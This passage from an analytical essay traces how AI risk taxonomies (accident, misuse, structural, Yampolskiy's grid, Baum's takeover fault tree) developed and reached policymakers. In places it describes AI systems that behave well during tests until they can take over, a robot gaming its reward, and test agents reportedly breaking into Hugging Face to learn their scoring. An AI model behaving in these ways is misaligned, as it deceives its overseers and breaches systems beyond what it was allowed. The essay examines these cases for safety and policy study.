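The list of topics also reflects the Report's scope. The 2025 edition covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright as well. After a consultation, Bengio and colleagues limited the new edition to risks that arise at the frontier of AI's capabilities, partly to complement a United Nations scientific panel with a broader remit. Listing two topics under systemic risks therefore doesn't imply that they think there are only two such risks.

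### What "malfunction" leaves out of "accident"

"Malfunction" places the fault in the machine, whereas the 2019 accident perspective focuses on the engineers. If one company releases an unreliable medical chatbot too early and another releases one after every reasonable test, both chatbots can malfunction in the same way, and the word gives no reason to treat the companies differently. Bengio and colleagues do discuss developers' behavior, but in their chapter on risk management.

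Loss of control also fits awkwardly under "malfunction". Bengio and colleagues define it as AI operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain control. In February 2026 they judged that existing systems lacked the capabilities for this, but said models were increasingly distinguishing tests from real use. A system that recognises a test and behaves well until it ends may be working very well in engineering terms. Google DeepMind put such cases in a separate area, misalignment, while the Report groups them with invented facts and faulty code. However, "malfunction" describes a steady stream of wrong answers better than "accident" does, because it does not suggest a single sudden event.

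Three documents put excessive trust in AI under different headings. Arnold and Toner treat it as a failure of assurance, and so as part of an accident. In one of their scenarios, dispatchers in New York notice that software is sending emergency calls to only a few hospitals in Queens, but they do not intervene, because its strange decisions have worked before. *Frontier AI* discusses overreliance under loss of control, because a society can become dependent on systems it cannot easily remove. Bengio and colleagues discuss it under systemic risks, as a threat to people's ability to make informed choices. Each placement is reasonable, since overreliance could contribute to any of these harms. But someone classifying the New York case with Bengio and colleagues' 2026 categories might record the software's error as a malfunction and overlook the dispatchers' failure to correct it.

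### What "systemic" leaves out of "structural"

Job losses fit both terms. Bengio and colleagues report that economists disagree about how large the effect will be. In the early evidence, they found no effect on overall employment but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing.

Their other systemic risk, to human autonomy, is less clearly structural. They report early evidence that reliance on AI tools can weaken critical thinking, and that a small share of AI companion users show signs of increased loneliness. A user could avoid much of this harm by using the tools differently, whatever everyone else did, so the counterfactual test would not count that part as structural. The harm becomes a problem for society because so many people use the same products.

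AI's effect on nuclear deterrence is a structural risk in the 2019 article, but it has no obvious place under the Report's definition of systemic risk, because it can arise without widespread deployment of AI across the economy. Another of the 2019 examples, the balance between attackers and defenders in cyberspace, appears in the Report under cyberattacks. Bengio and colleagues say it remains uncertain which side AI will help more, whereas Zwetsloot and Dafoe were more concerned with how an advantage for attackers would change states' incentives.

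The Report discusses competition in its chapter on risk management, not its chapter on risks. Bengio and colleagues write that the pace of development can create pressure to put speed ahead of managing risk, and that developers have incentives to keep important information private. This placement has some merit, because the chapter is about what governments and companies can do. But a reader who uses the three categories as a summary of the Report will miss the structural cause that Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought policymakers most needed to see.

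The EU's AI Act uses "systemic" in yet another sense. As Bengio and colleagues point out, it applies the word to general-purpose models that pose risks of large-scale harm. A model that could help terrorists make a biological weapon would therefore seem to pose a systemic risk under the Act, though the Report would classify the danger as misuse.

### Influence or independent convergence?

Several people associated with the 2019 framing could have influenced the Report. Dafoe, Brundage, Toner and Whittlestone were among its roughly 70 informal reviewers. Brundage and Toner had signed the 2018 report on malicious use with Dafoe, and Whittlestone had co-written *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*. GovAI and Google DeepMind reviewed the Report as organisations. None of the people who wrote the earlier classifications appears among the Report's writers, senior advisers or informal reviewers,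 though Zwetsloot doesn't either.

The British papers also share contributors with the Report. Yoshua Bengio, Arvind Narayanan and John McDermid were on the expert panel that commented on *Frontier AI*, and all three later worked on the Report, which Bengio chaired. Christiano was also on the panel, and he is a plausible source for the passage on gradually handing decisions to AI, which resembles the scenarios safety researchers knew from his *What failure looks like*. But reviewers usually comment on a draft that already has its headings, and the list of panel members does not show what each of them suggested.

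The categories themselves say little about influence, since misuse and accident are such common headings. Only a match on structure would be good evidence.

The Report's third category, systemic risks, better matches Karnofsky's "other risks" of 2016. Both come from the widespread use of AI and include effects on employment. The similarity does not prove that the Report drew on his essay, because anyone who divides harms into deliberate and unintended ones will soon notice that mass unemployment does not fit well under either and needs another category.

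Readers can trace Zwetsloot and Dafoe's influence on the HSToday article. Its writers use the term "structural risks" for the ways AI shapes its social and geopolitical environment, and cite Zwetsloot and Dafoe for examples that include nuclear deterrence and the balance between offence and defence. But they change the framing considerably. They put misuse and accidents into one category, make misaligned objectives another, and leave out the reverse influence, of competitive pressure on how people build AI. Like Zwetsloot and Dafoe, they tell readers to look beyond accidents and misuse, but mainly because they are worried about how AI systems choose their actions.

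HSToday also cites Bostrom, for a 2012 paper in which he argued that agents with different final goals would pursue many of the same intermediate goals. His influence on this article, as on Ngo's course, therefore came from an argument about AI behaviour rather than from either of his classifications.

The headings in the government documents show no comparable sign of the 2019 article. Their third category is "societal" or "systemic", and its main topics are work, information and personal autonomy. Most likely, officials and their advisers used a division that was already common before 2019 and added social problems already on the political agenda. Dafoe and others may have encouraged them to write about competition as well. But economists and arms-control specialists had long studied competitive pressures, and *Frontier AI* explains them in ordinary economic terms, as a market failure.

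### The AI Risk Repository as a policy tool

Yampolskiy's categories could also reach officials indirectly, through the Causal Taxonomy that the Repository's reviewers adapted from his grid. There is some official demand for such tools. *The AI risk repository* quotes the US–EU Trade and Technology Council, which called shared terminologies and taxonomies essential if different approaches to managing AI risk are to work together.

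The reviewers suggest that regulators could use the database to clarify vague legal terms such as "harm" and "high-risk AI system", and that companies could use it to help them comply with the EU's AI Act. They also suggest that auditors could organise their work by its seven areas of harm. These proposals are not evidence that any government has used the taxonomy.

*The AI risk repository* suggests applying the causal categories directly to regulation. Regulators would address the risks caused by human decisions, 37 or 38 per cent of the total by its count, through training requirements, and the 42 per cent caused by AI systems through technical standards. This is too simple, because nearly half of the human-caused risks involve people who intentionally do harm after deployment, and training will not stop them. The reviewers also note that many supposed AI risks require people to act during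 design, development or governance. A regulator would have to consider intent and timing as well as who or what caused the harm.

The reviewers have not yet tested whether people outside their team would classify new risks the same way. Consistency matters more in law than in research, because a company's duties could depend on which category an official chose.

Stephen Casper co-wrote the Repository paper and belonged to the 2026 Report's writing group. Mylius, who produces the automatic classifications for the AI Incident Database, reviewed the Report informally. Bengio and colleagues also name that database as a source of evidence on harm from AI-generated fakes, though for that purpose they needed only the incidents and not their causal labels.

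None of the government documents bases its main headings on Yampolskiy's division of risks into those that arise before deployment and those that arise after. That division would be the most distinctive sign of his influence.

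## Did the place of publication make the difference?

Officials may have come across the 2019 article and never seen the earlier classifications. Someone in government who followed Lawfare for its coverage of surveillance or cyber operations could read the article free in about ten minutes, but had little reason to open the proceedings of an AI workshop, buy a technical volume from CRC Press, or search a journal of experimental AI. If this explanation is right, Zwetsloot and Dafoe's ideas didn't have to be better than the earlier ones to catch on with officials.

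### Length, access and readers

Length and access do not explain the difference in reception well. Yampolskiy put his taxonomy online for free in November 2015. It has about 2,800 words without the references, and the article by Zwetsloot and Dafoe has about 2,500. The workshop version, *Taxonomy of pathways to dangerous artificial intelligence* (2016), fills six pages in the proceedings. Barrett and Baum also released a free version of their article the year before the journal published it. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* cost money, but it was a bestseller and almost certainly had more readers than a typical Lawfare commentary.

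| Work | Form | Access | Likely readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, *Information Hazards* | Journal article, 36 pages | Journal; free copy online | Philosophers |
| Bostrom, *Superintelligence* | Book | For sale | General readers |
| Yampolskiy | Workshop paper, 6 pages | Free preprint from November 2015 | AI researchers |
| Barrett and Baum | Journal article | Free preprint from 2016 | Risk analysts and AI researchers |
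| Sotala | Book chapter | For sale; free summary on a forum | AI safety researchers |
| Turchin and Denkenberger | Journal article | Journal; free copy online | Scholars of technology and society |
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Web commentary, about 2,500 words | Free from February 2019 | People in national security law and policy |

The last column is mostly a guess based on the outlet, since few of these authors name their intended readers. But an official looking for a classification of AI risks could have read most of these works for free. Lawfare's advantage was with officials who weren't looking for one. Publishing there also had a disadvantage, because academic reviews often exclude commentaries.

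### The authors' positions

The effect of the outlet is hard to separate from the effect of the authors' jobs, because people with their posts could probably have got a hearing from officials whichever website had published them. Besides his doctoral work at Yale, Zwetsloot had an affiliation with Dafoe's centre at Oxford and a research fellowship at CSET, the Georgetown University think tank that later published Arnold and Toner's brief on AI accidents. According to CSIS (2021), the Washington think tank he joined next, he was on CSET's founding team and had earlier been a policy analyst at OpenAI. He and Dafoe thank OpenAI and the Future of Humanity Institute for institutional support.

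Yampolskiy's taxonomy had backing too, with part of its funding coming from Elon Musk and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. Yampolskiy thanks Baum, Barrett and Turchin for comments on a draft, so the people who wrote three of the earlier classifications were in direct contact. This group studied catastrophic risk, while the people Zwetsloot and Dafoe thank included AI governance specialists, some of whom later advised governments.

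The fame of the institution doesn't explain the difference either, since Dafoe's centre, GovAI, was part of the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom founded. GovAI was also small. Its annual report for 2019 lists a core team of seven researchers, 16 affiliates and collaborators, nine academic publications and four op-eds.

### Did people carry the framing further than the page?

Dafoe also presented the framing in a talk, whose audience could have learned it without visiting Lawfare. The Future of Life Institute posted the slides online in 2019, under the heading "Structural Risks from Artificial Intelligence" and the names of Dafoe and Remco Zwetsloot. The slides list "structural sources of risk" alongside accidents and misuse. They also list political challenges from near-term AI, such as inequality, surveillance and instability between nuclear powers, and say that competition makes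 many of them worse.

Dafoe's 2020 essay, *AI Governance*, reached more people because it became a core reading in the AGI Safety Fundamentals course. He posted it on his own website, and the Future of Humanity Institute hosted a copy with a section headed "Misuse Risks, Accident Risks, Structural Risks". Neither is a policy outlet. Dafoe later moved to Google DeepMind, where he is Director of Frontier Safety and Governance, according to the Oxford Martin School. A 2025 safety paper he wrote there with Shah and colleagues cites the Lawfare article when discussing structural risks. The article gave the team something to cite, but they would probably have known about it wherever it was published, because Dafoe had co-written it.

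Zwetsloot had better access to Washington but seems to have done less with the framing. At CSET he led work on the American AI and semiconductor workforce that produced more than a dozen reports. CSIS hired him to study that workforce, the immigration of scientists and engineers, research security, and technological competition with China. CSIS noted that White House reports, congressional testimony and the National Security Commission on AI had cited his work. Those citations are good evidence that officials read him, but he had written mostly about workers and visas by then, so we can infer little from them about whether officials read the 2019 article.

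In 2022 Remco Zwetsloot became co-founder and executive director of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, according to his directory entry on The Org. Horizon trains people in technology policy and helps them find placements of one or two years. These include placements in Senate offices, congressional committees, the Department of Defense and think tanks, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* Horizon's first funder was Open Philanthropy, which had warned of misuse and accidents years before. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* reports that all the fellows who had finished the programme by then had stayed in policy or public service.

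The AI and biotechnology policy fellowship that Zwetsloot founded is a very good way to put an idea in front of congressional staff. But the fellows have much else to learn, so his role as founder is weak evidence that they learned his three terms.

CSET had its own route into government. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* reports that the Biden administration brought in Benjamin Buchanan, a senior CSET employee, to help write its AI policies, while Georgetown kept paying his salary and the government reimbursed the university. Buchanan and Zwetsloot both worked at CSET, but that doesn't mean Buchanan shared Zwetsloot's way of dividing up risks.

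Arnold and Toner's brief, published in July 2021 while Zwetsloot still worked at CSET, is a better test of how far the framing spread there. It discusses competitive pressure without citing the 2019 article or calling the pressure structural. Arnold and Toner may still have picked up the idea from Zwetsloot in conversation. But if even his colleagues left out the term, one shouldn't assume that people who passed through CSET took it to the White House.

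Of the people thanked in the article, Jade Leung has had the most prominent government career. She helped found GovAI, led governance work at OpenAI, and became chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute, according to GovAI's *Jade Leung*. In August 2025 she also became the prime minister's AI adviser, reporting directly to him and to the technology secretary (*Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser*, 2025). But the British government had settled on its categories for the Bletchley summit almost two years earlier, so this appointment can't explain them. She knew the framing well and can now raise it at the top of government, but it will take later British documents to show whether she has.

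### Yampolskiy's article for the World Economic Forum

Yampolskiy had tried writing for a policy-minded audience nearly three years before the Lawfare article. His *Fighting malevolent AI* appeared on The Conversation, a site where academics write for non-specialists. Phys.org, a science news site, carried it on 13 June 2016, and the magazine Inverse also carried it. The World Economic Forum, which brings political and business leaders together at Davos, published it as *These researchers are deliberately designing a malevolent AI machine* and filed it under international security.

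If publishing in a policy outlet were enough for a classification to be adopted, this article should have helped Yampolskiy's about as much as Lawfare helped Zwetsloot and Dafoe's. But none of the official documents on AI risk from the Bletchley summit or the scientific reports that followed it uses his categories as its main headings. This counts against the idea that the place of publication made the difference, but less strongly because the article barely presents his classification.

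He gives the scheme one sentence, where he calls its three external causes (purpose, mistake and environment) more likely than a machine becoming self-aware and rebelling. He leaves out the division into before and after deployment. An official who learned the scheme from that sentence could have borrowed only the three causes. Of these, only "environment" is distinctive enough to trace back to him, and a government would find it the least useful.

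Most of the article is about who might build a malevolent AI and what it might do. Yampolskiy lists nine kinds of perpetrator, including militaries, companies that want a monopoly, doomsday cults, and AI safety researchers who build something dangerous to keep their jobs. The outcomes he lists range from an AI that denies people the use of land, money or computers to the extermination of humanity. He complains that the law lags hopelessly behind the technology, and that only about 100 of some 10,000 AI researchers work full-time on the failures of more general systems. But his remedy is more research on malevolent AI, modelled on cybersecurity, where experts publish attacks so that others can defend against them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe, by contrast, told governments whom to consult and what kinds of institution to consider.

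The date also matters. Zwetsloot and Dafoe opened their 2019 article by saying that world leaders had woken up to AI "over the past year". In mid-2016 far fewer officials had the job of writing a national AI plan, and an article is easy to forget if nobody needs it yet. The two articles differ in outlet, text and year, so comparing them can't show how a fuller account of Yampolskiy's grid would have fared on Lawfare in 2019.

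### A preprint that found a wide audience

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) reached many readers without appearing on a policy website or in a journal. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, who worked at the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, released it as a preprint of more than 50 pages. It now has more citations than Yampolskiy's taxonomy. They explain in a footnote that they usually write for AI researchers but wanted to reach a wide audience, so they used pictures, stories and a simpler style. They also recommend policies in each chapter, such as legal liability for developers and international coordination to slow an AI race.

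*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* takes its classification partly from Yampolskiy. It divides catastrophic risks into malicious use, an AI race, organisational risks and rogue AIs, and describes their causes as "intentional", "environmental/structural", "accidental" and "internal". It credits these four causes to his 2016 workshop paper. Each corresponds, at least in name, to a column in his table, though the order differs.

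Hendrycks and colleagues completely changed the environmental column. They use it for competition that pushes companies and armies to deploy unsafe systems, which Yampolskiy's grid did not include. He didn't use the word "structural" either, and they may have taken it from the 2019 framing or from social science. In one of their examples, competition leads a company to spend less on information security, someone leaks its AI, and a malicious person uses it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted policymakers to trace harms back through chains like this.

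An obscure workshop paper could therefore still provide the outline for a widely read overview seven years later. Someone had to fill its categories with risks that people already worried about and explain them to non-specialists. This is strong evidence against the view that Yampolskiy's scheme was bound to remain obscure because of where it was first published. It is weaker evidence about officials, because citation counts mostly measure use by researchers. The preprint also appeared about half a year after ChatGPT, when almost any readable account of AI's dangers would have found more readers than in 2016.

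### Did the Lawfare article reach its intended readers?

The clearest uptake of the 2019 framing was among AI safety researchers, although publication in Lawfare should have helped most with officials. Safety researchers were also best placed to find the alternatives, since they routinely read free preprints like Yampolskiy's and Sotala had summarised his chapter on one of their forums. If venue explained the difference, we would expect officials to use all three terms and safety researchers to prefer a more detailed scheme from their own literature.

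Place of publication is a better explanation for writers on security and law. The HSToday article, which has apparent links to US intelligence, cites the Lawfare piece directly. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), a legal paper on the EU's AI law, does too. It names accident, misuse and structural risks together and gives references for each, including *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and Arnold and Toner for accidents, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe for structural risks. The author evidently saw no problem in citing a web commentary beside a technical paper. A citation doesn't show whether someone found the article on Lawfare or heard of it from a colleague, but writers in these fields are the most likely to have found it on the site.

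Lawfare's readership probably accounts for a few direct citations in security and law, and Dafoe's teaching and later work probably account for much of the uptake among safety researchers. Neither explains why readers with several schemes available found three terms from a short commentary more useful than grids and fault trees, or why governments kept "misuse" and some version of "accident" but not "structure".

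## Did policy readers avoid schemes about superintelligence?

Officials between about 2015 and 2019 may have ignored the earlier classifications because these dealt mostly with superintelligent systems, and officials preferred to read about harms they could already see. The claim about officials' preference holds fairly well, at least for the US government in 2016, but only some of the classifications dealt mostly with superintelligence.

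### How much of the earlier work was about superintelligence?

The explanation fits Barrett and Baum best, since they modelled only AI that becomes superintelligent by improving itself. They accepted that other kinds of AI could do great good or harm, but thought this scenario had attracted enough attention from scholars and the public to deserve its own treatment. The three failure modes in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* also cover only superintelligent AI.

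Even so, an official could have used parts of Barrett and Baum's paper. Barrett and Baum suggested that review boards could stop risky research projects, move money towards safer ones and set guidelines on what to publish. A national board couldn't review work done abroad, though they thought a treaty might solve this, and any board might miss a secret project. These are ordinary problems of research policy and would also arise for autonomous weapons.

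Yampolskiy's grid doesn't fit the explanation well, because six of its eight cells include something that people in 2015 knew from existing technology, such as military drones, stolen source code, programming bugs or misheard voice commands. He cites a news story about a bot that bought drugs and a fake passport online, and expects similar software to trade on inside information and cheat on taxes. Even in his cell for superhuman AI, he mentions IBM's Watson, which had learned to swear from bad data. The two cells without a familiar example cover alien signals and self-improving AI before deployment. However, an official would have had to pick out the familiar examples from among brain uploads and treacherous superintelligences.

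Turchin and Denkenberger gave present-day AI its own row, labelled "Narrow AI (now)". They describe a virus that scans a person's email and writes a convincing message in the same style. The 2019 article also uses automated phishing as an example. Sotala, too, included systems well short of superintelligence.

But Turchin and Denkenberger considered only catastrophes that end civilisation or the human species, and explicitly left out accidents with self-driving cars. They worried about the phishing virus because it might take over hardware around the world, including the control systems of nuclear weapons. So an official could have found familiar technology in their paper, but not harms on a familiar scale. The scale of the harm may have put policy readers off more than the intelligence of the machine, and nearly all the earlier classifications of AI risk share that scale, with Yampolskiy's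 the main exception.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe never mention superintelligence in their Lawfare article. The omission was probably deliberate, since in 2016 Dafoe had co-written a paper with Bostrom on policy for machine superintelligence and an article with the computer scientist Stuart Russell defending worries about existential risk. Deepfakes existed and the Uber crash had happened by the time the Lawfare article appeared, but its main structural example, an AI that makes nuclear deterrence unstable, was still hypothetical. Nuclear war is as severe as many of the scenarios in the earlier classifications, but security officials had studied that danger for decades.

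### What the White House heard and wrote in 2016

In October 2016 the Obama administration set out its view of AI in *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a report by the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the US government. The Council judged that concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy". It agreed with what it called the consensus of private-sector experts that general AI was at least decades away, and it pointed to a long history of excessive optimism about AI. In 1957, for example, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that computers would beat humans at chess within a decade, but it took 40 years.

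The Council's main argument, which did not depend on these dates, was that the government should adopt almost exactly the same policies in the near to medium term whether or not the fears were justified. The Council said the best way to prepare for speculative risks was to deal with the security, privacy and safety problems people could already see, while funding research on longer-term capabilities.

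This argument assumes that solutions to today's problems will carry over to much more capable systems. In the other direction, Turchin and Denkenberger thought that methods for controlling superintelligence would probably not work on narrow AI, because narrow AI depends mainly on the people who use it. If the two problems differ that much, a government that works only on today's systems may not be preparing for superintelligence. The Council's recommendation to fund longer-term research partly addresses this worry.

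Officials had heard about superintelligence by 2016. That year the White House co-hosted five public workshops, one of them on safety and control, and received 161 responses to a request for comments. At the first workshop, according to the Future of Life Institute, the AI researcher Oren Etzioni argued that there was ample time to address longer-term concerns later. Barack Obama told *Wired* magazine that he had directed his national security team to worry more about near-term threats, though he saw some prudence in watching for signs that general intelligence was approaching.

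The Council devoted less than a page to superintelligence and about two to safety and control, where it quoted a long list of problems from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, whose first author, Amodei, had spoken at the safety workshop. The list concerns a cleaning robot. If its designers reward it for an environment free of messes, it might switch off its vision so that it doesn't find any. This is the same kind of failure as Bostrom's perverse instantiation. The Council accepted the idea readily when the example was a household appliance, and presented it as a matter of giving machines common sense.

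Bostrom seems to have understood his audience. His submission to the White House recommended four "shovel ready" research topics. One was how to stop an algorithm from taking its objective too literally, which is perverse instantiation described as an engineering problem. Another was how to ensure that people can interrupt a system that has an incentive to resist.

Excerpts from his submission and others appear in MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016). MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, works on the risks of advanced AI, and it called the Council's report "very promising". It selected responses about safety and the long term, so they are not a representative sample, but several show what officials were hearing from sceptics:

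- Stephen Smith, of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, wrote that most AI researchers doubted the prospects of superintelligence as Bostrom's book described it. He still wanted a discipline of AI safety engineering, and warned of an "arms race" for speed in financial trading.
- The US Chamber of Commerce dismissed fears of rogue AI as a misunderstanding about sentient machines. It nevertheless thought it necessary to examine how people might use AI harmfully, "whether through error or malicious intent".
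- The Niskanen Center, a think tank, asked officials not to use alarming terms about a risk nobody could quantify. Barrett and Baum's fault tree, which contains no probabilities, would have failed that test.

The Chamber, a business group that thought worries about rogue AI were a mistake, used a phrase close to accident and misuse. Someone could use those two categories without taking a position on superintelligence. Smith's remark about trading shows that the idea of competitive pressure was acceptable to a sceptical audience more than two years before the Lawfare article.

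This evidence supports the second condition, but it comes from one government, whose administration left office three months after the report appeared. It also shows that officials were willing to support research on distant risks, but wanted a reason to act that did not depend on believing in those risks.

### The proposal to say "AI accidents"

Some people worried about superintelligence responded to this preference by suggesting different terms. *An intervention to shape policy dialogue, communication, and AI research norms* (Sharkey, 2017), posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposed that the AI safety community talk less about "AI risk" and more about "AI accidents".

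Sharkey thought that the term "AI risk" made sceptics and newcomers picture a science-fiction catastrophe. With the term "accident", they would see immediately that the danger did not require a malicious machine. The term would also place every case on one scale, from algorithms that unintentionally discriminate by race at the bottom, through a household robot that cooks the cat when told to cook something for dinner, to a superintelligence that turns the world into paperclips at the top. Sceptics could then agree to work on the lower part of the scale while disagreeing about the top.

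He expected this to help most in governments, where a junior official might fear ridicule for raising existential risk. If a department was already discussing accidents of every size, the largest ones would be on the agenda unless somebody removed them. He also pointed to engineering, where people talk about preventing car accidents or bridge collapses, not "car risk" or "bridge risk". One reader, a student of public policy, replied that people usually gave them a funny look when they mentioned AI risks, and that they would try the new phrase.

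Other readers objected. One wrote that AI researchers might agree to prevent accidents because they were thinking of self-driving cars. Supporters of long-term work would then use that agreement to promote a specific programme of research on superintelligence, and defend only the broad idea of preventing accidents when challenged. The reader wrote that they would meet less scepticism this way, "but only by conflating and muddling the issues". Another reader feared that money meant for the larger problem would go to ordinary robotics, because robots often crash into things. This reader thought the same had happened to nanotechnology when chemists relabelled their work to attract funding.

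A third objection was that the word "accident" suggests a departure from normal operation, whereas the worry about superintelligence is that a system will do great harm by operating exactly as specified.

The objectors were right that people can agree on the word "accidents" without agreeing on the problem. Supporting better testing of cars doesn't commit anyone to a view on whether superintelligence is possible. Sharkey was open about this, since his scale was meant to show where people disagreed, but a minister who reads only the word "accidents" won't see the scale. The Council had avoided the difficulty by discussing superintelligence openly, stating its doubts, and then treating safety engineering separately.

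The 2019 article has much the same advantage and drawback as Sharkey's proposal. Its definition of accident risk would cover a superintelligence with the wrong goals as well as a car that misreads the road, but the article mentions only the car. A reader could accept the category without considering superintelligence. Sharkey's post probably had little influence on this, since Open Philanthropy had been using "accident" for both kinds of case for about two years. One commenter also pointed out that DeepMind had just divided AI risk into "misuse and unintended consequences".

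### Have the earlier classifications returned since 2023?

Official language changed in 2023. That May, leading scientists and company executives signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Within weeks, President Biden and the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, agreed to work together on AI safety. Baum (2024) notes in *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models* that the possibility of AI taking over the world came up at a White House press conference that year. He adds that a British paper for the Bletchley summit considered existing language models as possible forerunners of systems that could take over.

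By September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies had signed a voluntary agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) and Forbes's *White House releases 'Accord' between billionaire AI execs* (2026). The accord uses the term in its title, but that doesn't show that the signatories had Bostrom's definition in mind.

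If their focus on superintelligence had been the only obstacle, the earlier classifications should have become more popular once officials took the subject seriously. Researchers did return to some of them. Hendrycks and colleagues borrowed Yampolskiy's four causes in 2023, and the AI Risk Repository adapted his grid a year later.

Baum's article is the clearest return to the fault-tree approach. He cites Barrett and Baum and Sotala as earlier risk analyses, and asks whether language models have the characteristics that such work considers necessary for a takeover. His simplified model has two factors:

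$$R = P_T(C_1 \ldots C_6) \times P_K(C_7)$$

The first factor covers six capabilities that might let AI systems take control: improving their own intelligence, strategic planning, manipulating people, hacking, developing technology and earning money. The second covers goals that would make the takeover catastrophic. These closely match the two halves of Barrett and Baum's tree. In July 2024 Baum judged that the language models of the time fell well short of what a takeover might need, and advised governments to watch for changes and act more aggressively if warning signs appeared.

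This is weak evidence of a revival, since Baum co-wrote one of the two analyses. He also avoids the terms "AGI" and "superintelligence" because he is interested in takeover, not in how intelligent a system is. He divides takeover scenarios into rapid ones, for which he credits Bostrom, and gradual ones, for which he credits Christiano and Andrew Critch. For a more detailed set of scenarios, he refers readers to a 2023 paper by Kilian and colleagues, although Sotala's chapter had offered one five years earlier.

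Officials have not followed the researchers. Official risk reports since 2023 still use the categories of misuse and some version of accident. The accord's provisions, as reported, concern how companies supervise themselves. They partly resemble Barrett and Baum's review boards, but auditors and board committees are standard in corporate law, so someone could propose them without using a fault tree.

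This test is less decisive because researchers had been using the later categories "misuse" and "accident" for at least seven years by 2023. An official who became worried about superintelligence could fit it under those headings without looking for new ones. The earlier classifications also predated ChatGPT, and a new reader had more recent accounts to choose from.

The specialists whom governments consulted had also changed their vocabulary. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, 2023), a history of the field, describes a shift from "superintelligence" towards "transformative AI", a term based on a system's effects. Researchers had come to find the older concept vague and had realised that not every existential risk depends on it. They had added misuse and nuclear instability to the dangers they considered, and social and political scientists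 had joined the field. So when officials became interested in superintelligence, many of their likely advisers were already thinking in terms closer to the 2019 article than to a fault tree.

For these reasons, the fact that the earlier classifications did not come back into use is only modest evidence against the idea that their subject limited their uptake. The reception of "structure" is better evidence that the subject was not the whole problem. Zwetsloot and Dafoe introduced the term to policy readers without mentioning superintelligence, yet governments did not make it one of their headings.

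## Was the 2019 framing easier to use?

Officials and safety researchers may have adopted the accident–misuse–structure framing because its three terms took less work to use than a grid or a fault tree. Four criteria make "easy to use" more precise. An easy scheme has few enough categories to remember, and boundaries clear enough for two people to put the same case in the same category. It also covers the cases its users have to deal with, and each category makes clear who can act. These criteria can conflict, because a scheme with few categories has to group unlike cases together.

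The 2019 framing does best on the first check because it has only three labels. Yampolskiy's grid has six (four causes and two stages), and Turchin and Denkenberger's has 18 (eight levels of AI and ten kinds of agency). The gap is smaller in practice, because a case can be both an accident and structural. The three labels, alone or in combination, give seven possible answers, one fewer than the eight cells in Yampolskiy's grid.

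### Five cases in three schemes

The other checks require cases, and the fatal Uber crash of 2018 is a good first one. Commentators initially blamed the self-driving car's vision system, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe report that the car detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. They say engineers had switched off the emergency braking so that the car would compare well with its competitors and impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit.

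Two cases come from Yampolskiy: a medical AI whose objective a hacker reverses, and an AI that behaves well until it can take over. Another, from the 2019 article, is the concern that AI could help a state find and destroy its rival's nuclear forces. The last is from July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined in, most often to learn how the test's scoring worked.

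| Case | Yampolskiy | Turchin and Denkenberger | 2019 framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber crash | By mistake, before deployment: engineers made a bad design choice in a test car | Narrow AI; the column depends on whether the driver, the software or the company contributed most | Accident, because nobody intended the crash; structure, because competition encouraged the choice |
| Hacked medical AI | On purpose, after deployment: a hacker alters a working system | "Human terror", which includes hackers; the level depends on the AI | Misuse, because a person acts with malice |
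| AI that waits to take over | Independently, after deployment: the danger comes from the AI itself | Young AI at the point where it rebels; non-aligned AI | Accident, because its makers did not intend this |
| Vulnerable nuclear forces | No cell: the AI can work properly and harm nobody directly | Narrow AI; interaction of agents, because each state fears the other | Structure, because AI changes the states' incentives |
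| Hugging Face break-in | Before deployment; by mistake or independently | Non-aligned AI; no level fits well | Accident, because OpenAI did not intend the attack; possibly structure too |

Yampolskiy's grid has no cell for the nuclear case. The nearest is "on purpose, before deployment", where he puts robot soldiers and cyber weapons, but those systems do the damage themselves. In the nuclear case, the AI might only process sensor data, as its makers want, and the danger comes from the rival's fear of losing its weapons. Using that cell because a military built the system deliberately would treat the builder's intentions as the problem, even though a state with purely defensive intentions could cause the same fear. Yampolskiy says in his conclusion that a well-designed, benign system may be risky because of its intelligence, speed and complexity, but he gives this risk no cell either, and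 it is different from the deterrence problem.

An investigator would learn more about what went wrong with the medical AI from Yampolskiy's grid than from the 2019 framing. A hacker, a programmer's bug or a cosmic ray could each reverse the AI's objective, and the grid has a separate column for each. The 2019 framing separates the hacker from the other two but counts both of those as accidents.

Turchin and Denkenberger's classification covers the nuclear case under the interaction of agents, though their own example of such interaction at the level of present-day AI is unemployment. The Uber crash is harder to place. They mention the safety driver, who wasn't watching the road, as an example of human error, but they name the software's ability to recognise pedestrians as the main contributor. The crash also fits their column for people who "rationally" take risks, which includes company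 owners who put profit ahead of safety. If Zwetsloot and Dafoe's account is right, better recognition would not have been enough to prevent the crash, because the car detected the victim in time but could not use its emergency brake.

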